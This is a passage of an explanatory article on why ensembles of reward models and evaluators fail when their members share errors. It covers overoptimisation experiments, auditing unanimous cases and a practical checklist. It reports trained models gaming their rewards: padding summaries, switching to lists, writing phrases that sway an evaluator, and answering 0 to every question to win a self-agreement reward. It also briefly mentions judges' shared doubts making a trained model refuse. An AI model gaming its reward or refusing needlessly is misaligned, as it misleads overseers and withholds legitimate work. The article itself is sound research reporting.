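where b̄ is a constant error that applies to all answers to the same prompt. That constant does not affect which answer wins. The second term depends on v, which shared errors keep from falling to zero. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, errors have a correlation of 0.5 and K is 32. The second term is 2.6 for one member and 2.1 for four, and it stays above 1.8 however many members the developer adds.

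The scores alone cannot show how large the members' shared error is, and the same is true of any numerical predictions. Afrin and Shihab prove that if an answer's quality falls and every member's error rises by the same amount, all the scores stay the same.

### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

An ensemble can still protect against errors that only some members make. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The table applies these to invented scores from three members:

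| Scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first and second answers have the same average score, even though the first may owe its score to one faulty member. The other two rules rank the second answer higher than the first because they penalise disagreement. If the third answer is bad but every member mistakenly scores it highly, all three rules still choose it.

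Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of people, both to measure true quality and to supply the training labels. In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final quality score by about 30% over single reward models. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, the improvement was about 75%. With these noisy labels, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, but selecting by the average did not.

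Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. Disagreement did work as a warning here. With the noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold when training used the average score, but only about 20% when training penalised the variance.

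These results are encouraging for errors that vary between members. But the reversed labels followed no pattern, so they could not lead every member to learn the same false preference, whereas consistent mistakes by human annotators could.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and came to a less favourable conclusion. They also tested whether members should differ from pretraining onward. Pretraining is the stage when a language model learns from a large body of text, and a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models per task, again with different seeds. Within each size, the 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on familiar data.

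Once they had to pick the best of 16 new answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reward models that shared their pretraining scored each other's top-ranked answers too highly.

For the largest reward models on a summarisation task, the researchers measured how often the selected summary beat one from the original language model, according to a still larger reward model:

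| What selected the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble members, so its errors could coincide with theirs. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a second judge, a language model that had not seen those data. Its ratings also favored ensembles, but they showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did.

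They then found five tricks that no ensemble prevented, because every member rewarded them. Training for helpfulness increased the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Training for good summaries doubled both their length and the length of the longest sequence they shared with the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer to get wrong. In each case the ensemble behaved much like its members.

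### Later results

Later theory supports both findings. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure. As the number of reward models, n, grows, a language model trained on their average score approaches the one that would result from training on the procedure's long-run average score, and the difference in true reward between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This limit is the ideal result if the long-run average is correct. If the reward models share a bias, the language model learns it no matter how many reward models are averaged.

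An ensemble can use less compute and keep the benefit. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads sharing one trunk did about as well as three complete reward models. That study also used a larger reward model as the ground truth, so it doesn't show how the heads would handle tricks like the five above.

Evaluator models from different families can also fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using an evaluator model's judgment of whether each answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without an answer key. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four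 evaluators from different families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

A little outside information did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator received the true answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it received 1%. This was one experiment on problems with checkable answers, so 1% may not be enough elsewhere.

A model rewarded for agreement can learn to agree without answering correctly. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model earned a reward when its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own answers. It learned to give the final answer 0 to every question, so its answers all agreed and it earned the full reward. In two examples, its working still contained the correct result.

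Shared errors can also make judges too strict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, the model they train refuses as a result, and that using a jury of several judges does not remove the doubt.

### When members disagree

Disagreement calls for a diagnosis, because the remedy for an unfamiliar input is useless for a noisy one. A user can start by measuring how far the input is from the nearest training inputs. If it is close, the next step is to obtain its label several times, from different people or by repeating the measurement. Three outcomes are common:

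| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The input is far from the training data | Unfamiliar input | Defer to a person or use a safe fallback, and label more inputs of this kind |
| It is close, and repeated labels match | Hard input | Label more inputs near it or improve the model |
| It is close, and repeated labels differ | Noisy outcome | Report probabilities, or measure something else that could settle the answer |

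These checks take time, and a decision may be needed before they are done. A simple rule is to have a person review the case when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the threshold is a 2% chance. The same rule applies when members agree. A claim accepted by three independent models has a 0.14% chance of being false, so it needs no review. With the shared 5% error rate, that chance rises to about 6%, and the claim should be reviewed.

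Review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is more likely to be right than the ensemble. Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the members' predictions, or they may adopt the ensemble's mistake. When nobody can review the case in time, the system should stop if it can do so safely. A robot arm can usually hold still, but an aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying.

### When members agree

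Agreement needs a check that does not rely on the members, such as distance from the training data. Midnight is six hours from the last garden reading, so a distance alarm would flag it even if all five curves levelled off and agreed. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, comparing the share of list-style answers with the preference data would have exposed the shift from 8% to 50%. But the user has to choose which features to compare, and a distance based on the wrong ones will miss the change. Distance also cannot reveal a faulty thermometer, because its noon readings are close to the training data.

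Comparing each prediction with what happened can reveal such errors after the event. Khan and Šiljak's robot detected most shoves from its prediction errors when disagreement missed them. A system can then stop its next action, but it needs an independent measurement of the outcome, since the faulty thermometer's readings would agree with the forecasts based on them.

Data from another source can help reveal errors that the members share before the outcome is known. A second thermometer in a different part of the garden is more useful than a sixth curve fitted to the first one's readings. In a system that trains on its own scores, a small set of problems with known answers can provide this check.

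An outside check also makes errors, and like faulty labels, these can look like errors that all members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside checks can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. An exact test and a human reviewer might meet that condition, but two similar language models probably would not. The researchers also compared two reward models from different families, both kept out of the ensembles. The rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

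### Auditing unanimous cases

The most direct check is to take a random sample of the cases on which all members agree and have people establish the correct answers. If a share p of the unanimous answers is wrong, an audit of n cases finds no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

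Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore puts the error rate below about 1%. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%. Putting the rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no errors, so this method requires a large audit when even rare errors are unacceptable.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers find every error in the sample. If they miss half, a clean audit of 300 cases only supports an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate.

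It also holds only for the kinds of input the user sampled. Suppose half a percent of unanimous cases come from an unusual type of scanner and the members are always wrong on them. An audit of 300 cases has a 22% chance of including none. If a hospital then buys more of these scanners and they supply a fifth of its unanimous cases, the error rate among those cases rises to 20% without any change in the models. The user should repeat the audit whenever the source of the inputs changes, and should sample rare but important groups separately.

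Selection has the same effect. An audit of 300 random essays has a 74% chance of missing the trick that occurs in one essay in 1,000, but a program that submits the best of 1,000 essays will probably exploit it. The audit therefore has to sample the essays the program submits.

### Checklist

1. Count on labelled cases how often all members are wrong together, and use that figure to decide how much unanimity is worth.
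2. Compare the cost of an error with the cost of a review before setting a threshold.
3. When members disagree, check whether the input is unfamiliar, hard or noisy before collecting more labels.
4. When they agree, check the distance from the training data and look for evidence from another source.
5. Record outcomes and compare them with the predictions.
6. Audit a random sample of unanimous cases, and repeat the audit when the inputs change.
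7. If a search or a training process selects inputs for their scores, audit what it selects.
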